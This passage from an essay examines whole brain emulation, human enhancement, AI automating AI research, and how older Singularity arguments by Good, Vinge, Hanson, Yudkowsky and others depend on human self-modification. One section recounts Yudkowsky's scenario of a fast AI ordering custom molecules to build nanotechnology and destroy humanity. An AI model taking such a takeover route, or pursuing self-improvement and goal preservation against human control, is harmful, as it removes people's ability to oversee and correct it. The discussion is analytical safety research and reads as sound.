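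A map shows which neurons connect, but not everything about how each one behaves. To learn the rest, researchers need to record living neurons, and no one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and half the worm's neurons, and they are usually too slow to catch every signal. The worm is hard to record because it twists as it crawls, so a small nervous system is not always easy to emulate.

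### The virtual fly

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae, and ate. According to Carboncopies, a brain emulation nonprofit, the company's chief executive then seemed to confirm online that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Millions of people saw the posts.

The company's explanation was much more modest. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model with about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections, which exchanged signals with a simulated body every 15 milliseconds. A real fly's brain controls its body through more than a thousand descending neurons. The model used a handful of them to steer software that engineers had separately trained to walk like a fly. The visual system was running, but the company called its activity somewhat "decorative" because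 it had little effect on the fly's behavior. The model largely lacked learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

Researchers at the University of Washington showed that a convincing walk is poor evidence that a simulated brain is a faithful copy. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a model of a worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly's body through a trainable network, then rewarded the combined system for moving like a fly until it walked. Worms have no legs, but one reviewer noted that the worm's natural rhythms might still have helped. Another wanted the researchers to repeat the experiment with random wiring, which would show whether the worm's connections mattered.

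Even a perfect model of the brain might leave out part of what controls behaviour. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026, that extends beyond the brain into the rest of the body. The map suggests that many local circuits coordinate behaviour, with less central control than researchers had assumed.

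The absence of learning matters most for self-modification. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* explains that most current models freeze the strength of their connections. A frozen copy of a person might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories, so it could not study neuroscience. To build a copy that learns, researchers would have to find out how synapses change over hours and days. The methods that show synapses clearly enough destroy the tissue, so researchers cannot use them to observe the same synapse twice. An upload would need a working learning rule before it could improve that rule, and scientists do not yet know enough to provide one.

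### Estimates for a human brain

Researchers have already run a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes a 2024 project at Fudan University that used 14,000 graphics processors, the chips that also run most AI, and took ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. But the researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation therefore lacked the structure that would make it a particular person's brain.

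Schons, who led the 2025 report, expects an accurate model of a fly or young fish in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse model might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human model by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic. The human model could take 20 to 50 years longer, which puts the end of his range in the 2090s.

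Yudkowsky's date of 2040 is therefore early, but not extremely so. However, Schons expects the first human model to combine data from many brains and to have no individual's memories or personality. It would not be an upload in the sense the Extropians cared about, so den Otter could not have used it to transform himself.

Progress could be faster than this suggests. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that checking a complete mouse connectome by hand would cost $7–21 billion, and that the project could take 17 years. Schons now thinks $100 million and five years might be enough. Better AI has cut the checking roughly eightyfold, and researchers can swell brain tissue until ordinary microscopes can see its synapses. He doubts that AI will speed up everything else as much, because people still have to prepare and image physical tissue.

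The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a different approach, a plan to collect data for five years and train a model of the human brain on it. The article reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. Such a model could predict brain activity without being an emulation, and researchers who edited it would learn little about how to edit a person.

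The first uploads would also be expensive to run. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that each would need 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips to run at human speed, mainly to hold its synapses in memory. At 20,000 chips each, the world's supply of AI computing at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 uploads. Yudkowsky had imagined a first upload living through a day every second, which is 86,400 times human speed. If speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, that would take 1.7 billion chips, over 40 times the world's supply. Adding chips might speed up one mind by less than that, since the processors at Fudan spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another.

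### Implants and embryo selection

Electrodes implanted in the brain can already help some people with paralysis move a cursor or produce speech. But Schons puts the usual limit at about 1,000 recorded neurons, or one in every 86 million, whereas Leitl had a million wires in mind. Each electrode also damages some of the tissue it passes through. None of these devices makes a healthy adult better at reasoning.

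Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can test several embryos and, without editing any genes, pick the one with the highest predicted intelligence. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani and colleagues estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points over a randomly chosen embryo. Better genetic predictions would raise this. If a test accounted for a fifth of the variation in intelligence in the population, and half of that fifth also appeared among siblings, the best of ten embryos would gain about 7 points on average.

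If the average rose seven points, from 100 to 107, about four times as many of these children would score above 145. A society that wanted more exceptional scientists might find that worthwhile, but a child born in 2027 will not turn 25 until 2052.

### How far AI improves AI

While human enhancement has barely begun, AI companies now use AI to build AI. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Most described the same progression, in which AI would first make researchers faster, then handle parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally carry out whole research cycles. Researchers at the leading companies tended to take an intelligence explosion more seriously than academics did. Field and colleagues wrote at the time that AI had not yet been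 able to improve itself recursively.

AI has improved particularly fast at programming. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025), Ege Erdil, whose company makes data for automating software engineering, said that AI was very far from doing even fairly simple programming jobs by itself. In 2026 the research groups Epoch AI and METR released MirrorCode, a test in which an AI must write a working replacement for a program that it can use but whose source code it cannot see. Clark (2026) reports in the newsletter *Import AI 467* and the issue before it that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 completed one such task in 14 hours for $251. Epoch and METR thought the task would take a person between two and 17 weeks. At least one attempt was perfect for 17 of the 25 programs.

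Companies' own tests show a similar change. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an experiment in which the company asked people to program a four-legged robot. In August 2025 people with Claude's help took 181 minutes, and Claude could not do the tasks alone. By May 2026 a newer version had finished all but one of the tasks by itself in under ten minutes.

These tests have clear goals, so an AI can tell when it is getting closer, but research often lacks such goals. In another 2026 experiment, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and asked the papers' authors to grade its work. The authors rejected both attempts. The AI had solved the engineering problems, but it settled on a narrow approach too early and was bad at abandoning ideas that were not working. Two papers are a small sample, and companies have released better models since.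 Still, this experiment comes closer than MirrorCode to testing whether AI can decide how to improve AI.

Clark reports that when Anthropic used AI agents to research how humans can supervise AI, it had to give some of them promising directions before they did well. But OpenAI's models solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, including some that specialists cared about a great deal. People had posed those problems, but solving them took more than routine engineering.

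Another common measure is the share of a company's code that AI writes. According to Transformer, Google put it at over 25 per cent in 2024 and Microsoft at 20 to 30 per cent in 2025, and such figures have risen steeply since. They measure how much coding people have handed over, not how much faster research has become. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast, because choosing experiments, waiting for computers and interpreting results still take as long as before.

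None of these measures captures the feedback that makes improvement recursive. A model could write all the code for its successor and still contribute little to making the successor better. To measure the feedback, a company would need to know how much sooner its next model arrived because the current one helped, and whether the next model then helped more. It would also have to separate this from the effects of hiring more people and buying more chips.

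People inside the companies take the possibility seriously. In 2026 about 1,300 employees, including chief scientists and chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the statement, as Clark quotes it, the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and the signers wanted the US government to support international work on ways to slow it down if necessary.

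### Whether today's AI is a seed AI

Yudkowsky thought source code was the natural domain of AI, and that AI should first earn money by helping programmers find mistakes and write software more cheaply. The profits would attract an industry, which would improve the AI. Companies now do much the same. But after founding the Singularity Institute, he wrote that starting an AI industry might be unnecessary, since a small private team might be able to build a seed AI directly.

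He was much less accurate about how people would build it. He rejected the idea that a mind could come from a few simple principles and a lot of hardware, and expected the work to require a "tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding and architectural design". Today's systems need skilled engineering, but most of their abilities come from training very large networks on text that people wrote, and then training them further on tasks.

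Today's AI is not a seed AI as the term was used in 2000, because it cannot simply read and rewrite its own design. Its abilities lie in an enormous set of numbers that neither it nor its makers can read as a program. The code that trains it is readable, and AI can help improve that code. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, looks for better algorithms, including ones for training the models it runs on. But to benefit from most such improvements, a company has to train a new model, which takes chips, electricity, money and somebody's decision to go ahead.

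Modern AI resembles an upload more than a seed AI in how hard it is to understand. It has progressed anyway because companies can train another model with more computing power or a better method without first understanding the old one. This makes training what Chalmers calls an extendible method. There is no such method for uploads unless somebody can rerun the growth and education of a human brain.

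Together, people, companies and models form a system that is improving itself in Forethought's broad sense, which allows humans to do much of the work. The system would be closer to the process described in 2000 if the models chose the research, judged the results and trained their successors without waiting for humans. Competition gives companies a reason to move in that direction. One professor told Field and colleagues that once AI could run whole research cycles, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people from the process.

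### The present case for enhancing humans first

Yudkowsky is among those who now want to reverse the order he recommended in 2000. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, calls for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. He has also suggested using that time to make humans more intelligent, so that they can work out how to build AI safely.

Uploads are appealing because they would start with human motives. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes two ways this could help. Emulation could replace other routes to powerful AI, or many copies of trusted people could help to manage a dangerous period. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that an upload allowed to modify itself would be a mostly aligned general AI "in a sense", but warns that such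 a person would be extremely powerful and cut off from humanity. It concludes that research towards emulation will probably do more harm than good, even though a successful emulation might not.

The most common objection is that enhancement will come too late. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* forecasts human-level general AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Even the optimistic date for a human emulation is later. Schons became interested in emulation partly because he hoped it would make AI share human values, but he is now less sure because AI has developed so quickly.

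Superintelligent AI could not help uploads come first, because it would already exist. Even with its help, researchers would still have to grow neurons, measure how they change, test the method on mice, and then preserve, slice and image a human brain. According to the 2026 analysis, this would take at least about six months even if almost everything worked the first time, and more likely over a year. Scanning one brain within a year might require 16,000 microscopes and over a thousand laboratory workers.

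This is the deadline argument of 2000 with AI in place of nanotechnology. Enhancement is too far away and too hard to speed up, so it will arrive too late. In 2000 Yudkowsky could respond by speeding up AI, the technology he wanted to arrive first. Supporters of enhancement have no comparably quick option, so their plan depends on slowing AI down.

The delay would have to be long. A two-year pause might help people who are trying to make AI safe, but a child chosen as an embryo at the start would still be a toddler when it ended. A 25-year pause might be long enough for the first such children to become researchers and to reach Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, but it would not reach his pessimistic one. A drug or gene therapy that substantially raised adult intelligence would greatly shorten the wait, but none exists yet.

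## Which arguments from around 2000 depend on human self-modification

A plan to enhance humans before anyone builds superintelligent AI clearly depends on human enhancement. The dependence is often harder to judge in arguments from around 2000, because their writers moved freely between AIs, uploads and people with better brains. One way to find out is to list an argument's premises, remove or reverse any about people modifying their own minds, and check whether the conclusion still follows. This test doesn't show whether the other premises or the conclusion are true.

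### Good's machines

The oldest and simplest argument is Good's, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), that a machine able to surpass every person at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument doesn't involve people modifying their own minds. He thought people would have to understand more about the human brain, or about thought, before they could design the first ultraintelligent machine, but studying a brain is much easier than modifying one. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. He also guessed that the first would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which describes today's AI fairly well, though he thought it would probably arrive before 2000.

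Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has gaps, and human self-modification does little to fill them. Each gain might be smaller than the last, as Hanson argued. Unenhanced humans might also be unable to build the first machine. Enhanced humans might then manage it, so enhancement is at most a backup for the first step. Creating an upload would not be enough to start the explosion, because Good's argument starts with a machine that surpasses every human, and an upload would at first be only as capable as the person it was copied from.

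When Good wrote in his last clause that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, he took for granted that people could not upgrade themselves as fast as the machines improved. Ray Kurzweil later denied this assumption.

### Vinge's several routes

Two of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence involve modifying people, either by linking their brains closely to computers or by improving their intelligence biologically. If neither works, superhuman intelligence could still come from AI or computer networks, so his forecast doesn't depend on human self-modification.

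Vinge's conclusion becomes less certain without the two routes that modify humans, though, because he gave the number of routes as a reason for confidence. If each route had an independent 30 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 76 per cent with all four routes and 51 per cent with the remaining two. But three of the four depend on better computer hardware. If those three always succeeded or failed together, the figures would be 51 and 30 per cent.

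In 1993 Vinge also thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than creating pure AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He was less sure by 16 September 1998, when he ranked the possibilities in a message to the Extropians list. He thought the most likely was a very sudden takeoff from large numbers of small, linked computing processes. The second was no Singularity at all, because programmers would fail to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification was third, tied with a gentler scenario in which humanity and its technology gradually come to act as one organism.

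In the same message, Vinge wrote that he liked uploading because it sidestepped most people's reasons for thinking AI impossible. But if uploads merely ran faster, he wrote, "the participants would not become much greater within themselves". He called this weak superhumanity, to distinguish it from thinking in better ways. So Vinge, too, thought that uploads would have to redesign themselves to go much further.

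Vinge's argument depends on human self-modification mainly for its hopeful outcome. The best outcome he could imagine was that "humans themselves would become their own successors", which requires people who can change. He was uneasy even about this, because amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and a creature built from scratch might be kinder than one that evolved by fighting. He also thought that a mind would have to keep growing to live indefinitely, and might eventually feel little in common with the person it had once been.

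### What the critics of 1998 granted

*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* mostly does not challenge the idea of human self-modification. Hanson, one of the commentators, accepted much of it. He expected that within a century uploads would speed themselves up and begin to explore changes to their own minds, and that the easiest changes would bring spurts of economic growth.

Hanson still did not expect an explosion. Average IQ scores had risen greatly but steadily during the twentieth century. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Hanson argued that a one-time gain in intelligence makes certain kinds of work cheaper, so the economy jumps to a higher level but need not grow any faster afterward. If he was right, Vinge's runaway progress would not follow even if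 human self-modification were feasible.

Max More's objection about the world outside the mind also applies to an enhanced person as much as to an AI. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought even a great leap in intelligence would change things gradually, because a superintelligence would need money and allies and would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations.

Alexander Chislenko doubted that more powerful hardware would help much without better ways of designing minds. He argued that if people could model a small insect in 1998, a million times more memory and speed would give them "a lot of very fast insects". This objection doesn't apply to an upload at first, because its mind already works, but it does apply once the upload tries to redesign itself.

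Bostrom came closest to treating uploads as essential. He expected that once hardware was good enough, programmers would probably create AI within a few years. But if the software turned out to be very hard to write, the first superintelligences might be uploads of outstanding people running at high speed. If uploading was also impossible, superintelligence would take longer to arrive.

The critics spent more effort on Vinge's claim that humans could not understand the world after the Singularity, any more than goldfish can understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can already reason about many kinds of mind. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would probably keep its makers' values, so anyone who knew those values could partly predict its behavior. Vinge admitted he had no decisive argument against Hanson. He kept his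 intuition that superhumans would be unknowable, but defended only the claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than before.

Hanson had wanted to discuss Vinge's bolder claim that superhuman AI would appear within decades and transform itself within a few years. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that superhuman AI might well appear at some point in the next billion years, but he thought few would endorse Vinge's view. After Vinge's replies, Hanson gave up trying to focus the debate. He complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about speed.

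Vinge described how he might turn out to be wrong. He imagined a law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Increasing that power from 1,000 units to a million would double the software's performance, but doubling it again would take a trillion units. He did not claim that the law was true, but he suggested a way to tell. If programmers kept engineering software in the traditional way, he would bet on the law. If they turned to less predictable, more biological methods, he thought the Singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in biological terms. Neural networks trained on data began to win major image recognition competitions in 2012, fourteen years after he wrote this.

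### Whether stopping AI would only delay superintelligence

If Vinge's law had been true, improving the biological brain might have been the only route left to superintelligence. Some people would go further and argue that even a successful ban on AI would only delay superintelligence, because enhanced people would reach it anyway.

This argument is easy to confuse with two weaker claims. Vinge argued that advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that forbidding them merely ensures that somebody else gets them. In July 1999 Yudkowsky told den Otter that shooting one AI programmer would only delay AI by a few years. Neither claim depends on people modifying their own minds. Both assume that other people keep working on AI, so they don't count against a ban that everyone obeys.

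Yudkowsky came close to the stronger claim in his comment on Vinge. He argued that even if unmodified humans could not write an AI, "transhumans or neurosurgically produced specialists" might still be able to. He was answering doubts about whether programmers were clever enough, but the same reasoning would apply to a ban if the enhanced people were willing to break it.

The stronger claim fails if human self-modification is impossible, and it fails in practice if self-modification is slow. Leitl thought each step of genetic enhancement would take two decades, so a fifty-year ban on AI would leave time for two steps. Even if each step added the 7 IQ points that embryo selection might achieve, the total gain would be 14 points, far short of superintelligence. Anyone who thinks AI would kill them would have good reason to want a delay of several centuries.

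Uploads might complete each step much faster. But a government serious about stopping AI would probably restrict the advanced chips that run it, and on present estimates a single upload would need at least 10,000 of them. The restriction would therefore also hold back uploads unless they were exempted.

### Whether AI or uploading should come first

In August 1999, Yudkowsky expected that, without his influence, war fought with nanotechnology would come first, then AI, then uploading. He was working on AI because it was the first desirable item on that list. "If it was the other way around I'd be a big uploading fan," he wrote, and he would not have bothered with AI "except as a toy".

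Yudkowsky's case therefore depended on uploading arriving late. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, Yudkowsky (1999) explained that he took his date for uploading, 2040, from a paper by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle. Den Otter compared this date with Yudkowsky's claim that virtually everything Drexler had described would exist within a year of the first assembler, a machine that builds things atom by atom. If powerful enough nanotechnology had arrived in 2010, as Yudkowsky soon came to expect, uploading might have followed years before his date for AI.

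His argument could still hold, because he expected a war soon after the first assembler, and uploading would be too late even if it came only a year after nanotechnology. But the argument would then depend on the war, so somebody who expected nanotechnology to arrive peacefully would have had little reason to agree with him about the order.

Yudkowsky's argument also depended on uploading being risky. In the July message he gave AIs at least a 10 per cent chance of being benevolent, and den Otter at most a 1 per cent chance of being among the first six people to upload. He concluded that AI was ten times the better bet. Den Otter had a much larger group in mind, which would improve his odds. If den Otter's chance of joining a group that survived and stayed in control had risen above 10 per cent, Yudkowsky's calculation would have favoured uploading. Without the claims that uploading would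 come late and be risky, Yudkowsky is left with his later argument that people can make an AI more trustworthy than any human.

Den Otter's plan required the uploads to stay roughly equal as they upgraded. Otherwise, one member of a group of 6,000 would pull ahead, and the other 5,999 would have to "meekly wait and hope" for mercy, the phrase he used for relying on an AI. He had some idea of this danger and wanted to try uploading first on animals, then on people who did not "grasp the full potential of being uploaded", presumably so that no test subject would take the lead.

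If nobody could upgrade, his plan would produce thousands of ordinary people running as software and no superintelligences. His reasons for distrusting AI would still hold, since they concern what a superintelligence would want, but they would support only stopping AI, not uploading.

### People who stay the same and people who keep up

Hanson's picture of a lasting upload society depends on brains being hard to redesign. In 1994 he expected people to surround their brains with artificial aids while "inside we would be basically the same sort of people", because they would understand so little about the brain. He added that evolution had mostly left old, complex parts of the brain alone and wrapped new ones around them. Assuming that people would stay basically the same let him apply ordinary economics to human motives, and so describe life after uploading in unusual detail.

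Some of Hanson's conclusions would still hold if minds were easy to redesign. Cheap copying would keep wages low whatever kind of mind the worker had. But employers could choose among edited minds as well as existing people, so selection would act on far more variation. Workers might no longer want leisure, friends or anything else that makes his uploads recognisable. How long his society lasts therefore depends on how soon its members learn to redesign themselves.

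Kurzweil, an inventor who did much to popularize the Singularity, assumed that people would change as fast as their machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029. Tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels would then connect neurons to artificial intelligence, and most of a person's thinking would gradually move outside their neurons. By 2045, his date for the Singularity, people and machines would have merged.

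Self-modification would spare humans from falling behind in the way Good expected only if their upgrades kept pace with AI. Sotala points out that a digital mind can move to more powerful hardware, while biological humans cannot drastically upgrade their brains. Kurzweil's answer was to add hardware outside the brain, but the brain would still slow the merged mind down whenever the rest had to wait for it. If neurons must do 1 per cent of the work at their usual speed, the merged mind can never be more than 100 times as fast as an unaided brain. To be 10,000 times as fast, it could leave the neurons at most 0.01 per cent of the work. An AI without neurons has no such limit, so the merged person either falls behind or becomes almost entirely a machine.

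Kurzweil accepted that the biological part would become very small but still regarded the result as human. Whether that counts as people keeping up depends partly on one's view of identity.

Connecting a brain to a computer is another difficulty. Vinge estimated in 1993 that even 100 bits per second would be very useful to some stroke patients, and that a link through the optic nerve might carry about a million. The optic link would require an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes, and it would use a path the brain already had. Adding a new path would be far harder, so he suggested growing the connections along with the brain, starting with animal embryos. If that is the only method that works, only people who have not yet been born could merge with machines.

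Kurzweil's record as a forecaster is not much help in judging his prediction that humans will merge with machines. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, which happened in 1997, and in 1999 that military drones would be commonplace by 2009. Both successes concern machines. He has put his own accuracy at 86 per cent, though some independent estimates are much lower. AI has advanced about as fast as he expected, but the human half of the merger has hardly started. If that continues, his forecast becomes the same as Good's, in which machines improve themselves without humans first modifying themselves.

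### The first mover

Yudkowsky's later work puts less weight on dates and more on which mind improves itself first. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky 2008), a book chapter drafted in 2006, describes a "first-mover effect", in which the future depends mainly on the nature of whichever mind first passes some threshold of intelligence. One such threshold is when the mind's self-improvement can sustain itself.

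The effect requires that the first AI past the threshold be able to destroy humanity if it is hostile, and to protect humanity from any later hostile AI if it is friendly. To show how an AI could destroy humanity, he imagined one that thinks a million times faster than a person. Once it could work out how proteins fold, it might order custom-made biological molecules by courier and use them to build nanotechnology within about a week. He estimated that the AI would experience that week as 19,500 years.

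He concluded from this that if AI grows slowly and one bad AI cannot do global damage, it may be enough for most AIs to be friendly, and laws can help bring that about. If there is a first mover, one project has to succeed on its first attempt. That is much harder technically, but a single group can try it. He thought raising a hundred million dollars, though difficult, was vastly easier than changing the politics of the whole world. He preferred to prepare for a first mover, partly because the same work would be useful even if none appeared.

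Yudkowsky wrote of the first "mind", so the first mover could in principle be an upload. Without human self-modification, the first mover is an AI, and the outcome depends entirely on whether it is friendly. If the argument includes human self-modification, it would matter just as much whether the first person to upgrade was kind and stayed sane.

The serious objections to the argument concern whether a single mind could get far ahead on its own. Yudkowsky's example of a first mover was the human species, which ended up with all the technology because it got slightly ahead of the chimpanzees. Hanson, in *Debating Yudkowsky*, attributed the human advantage to accumulating insights through culture, which language and free hands made far more useful. On that view, the winner was a large population that shared what it knew, so the example is weak evidence about what one isolated mind could do.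 In 1998, Sandberg had guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. Either an AI or an upload might reach the lower end of that range by copying itself.

The chapter also discusses human enhancement directly, and Yudkowsky was fairly pessimistic about it. He thought that upgrading an upload safely would require an excellent understanding of how the brain produces intelligence, and that anyone with that understanding could build an AI first. He compared upgrading a brain to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, since anyone who knew enough about flight to make the bird work could more easily build the aeroplane.

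He also thought modest enhancement would achieve little, because a project could hire someone who already had an IQ of 140 instead of raising an average person to that level. To change the odds, enhancement would have to produce people smarter than the best existing scientists. Those people would be further from the design evolution had tested, so they would be more likely to go insane. They might also be clever enough to write a self-improving AI themselves.

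Yudkowsky's most careful argument was against stopping work on AI safety in the hope that enhanced people would do it better. If enhancement arrives first, researchers lose little by having carried on, but if AI arrives first, stopping could be fatal. He therefore saw only a small range of cases in which waiting would help. This is a good argument against waiting idly, but it doesn't show that enhancement is useless. Yudkowsky said that he had no strong confidence that friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing people, and that he might "switch jobs" if somebody found a better method.

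### What Yudkowsky kept

On his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which includes the mailing-list debate with den Otter, *The Plan to Singularity* and *Creating Friendly AI*. But he has not rejected all of it. On the same page, he calls a chapter he wrote in 2002 a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved, though no longer useful for building AI. Several arguments from the earlier texts reappear in his later work.

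The biggest change was that he stopped believing superintelligence would be good whatever anyone did. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, he wrote that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and advised against giving an AI any fixed goals. He expected a superintelligence to work out what was right. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls still believing that the Singularity itself was invulnerable after he had accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity. This belief didn't depend on human self-modification, but giving it up completely changed his advice, because it had been his reason for wanting superintelligence as soon as possible.

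Yudkowsky kept the idea of an intelligence explosion, but his argument for it now starts with AI. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with Good's idea of machines that make themselves smarter. The economist Bryan Caplan responded to a list of Yudkowsky's premises about dangerous AI, which opened with the claims that an AI can have almost any goal and that it might harm people simply because it could use their atoms. An opponent could accept or reject both claims without having a view about uploads.

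He also kept the argument that a mind will try to preserve its goals, but he now applies it only to minds advanced enough to modify themselves precisely. This would exclude an early upload, which would have only crude edits to choose from. He wanted to develop a formal theory of how a mind could precisely modify even the part of itself that makes the changes.

His doubts about modifying brains also survived, as the 2008 chapter shows, but his view of what people should do about AI has changed. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* explains that he and Soares now regard catastrophe as inevitable if anyone builds superintelligence before solving how to align it with human interests. That argument for stopping applies whether or not people can be enhanced. Enhancement matters to his suggestion about how to use the time gained by stopping.

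### The arguments compared

| Argument | What it assumes about human self-modification | What is left without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Good: machines will cause an intelligence explosion | Nothing, except that people cannot upgrade fast enough to keep up | The explosion, but perhaps with humans taking part |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence will come by one of several routes | Some routes work by changing people | AI and networks, with less confidence and less hope for humans |
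| Stopping AI only delays superintelligence | Enhanced people could get there fairly soon | Nothing, if everyone obeys the ban |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: build AI before uploading | Uploading is late and risky | The claim that an AI could be more trustworthy than a person |
| Den Otter: upload first, as a group | Members can upgrade and stay roughly equal | His distrust of AI |
| Hanson: a lasting society of recognisable people | Redesign is hard | Cheap copies and low wages, among unfamiliar minds |
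| Kurzweil: people will merge with machines | Human upgrades keep pace with AI | AI that leaves people behind |
| Yudkowsky, 2008: the first self-improving mind decides the future | Nothing | The whole argument, with AI as the first mover |
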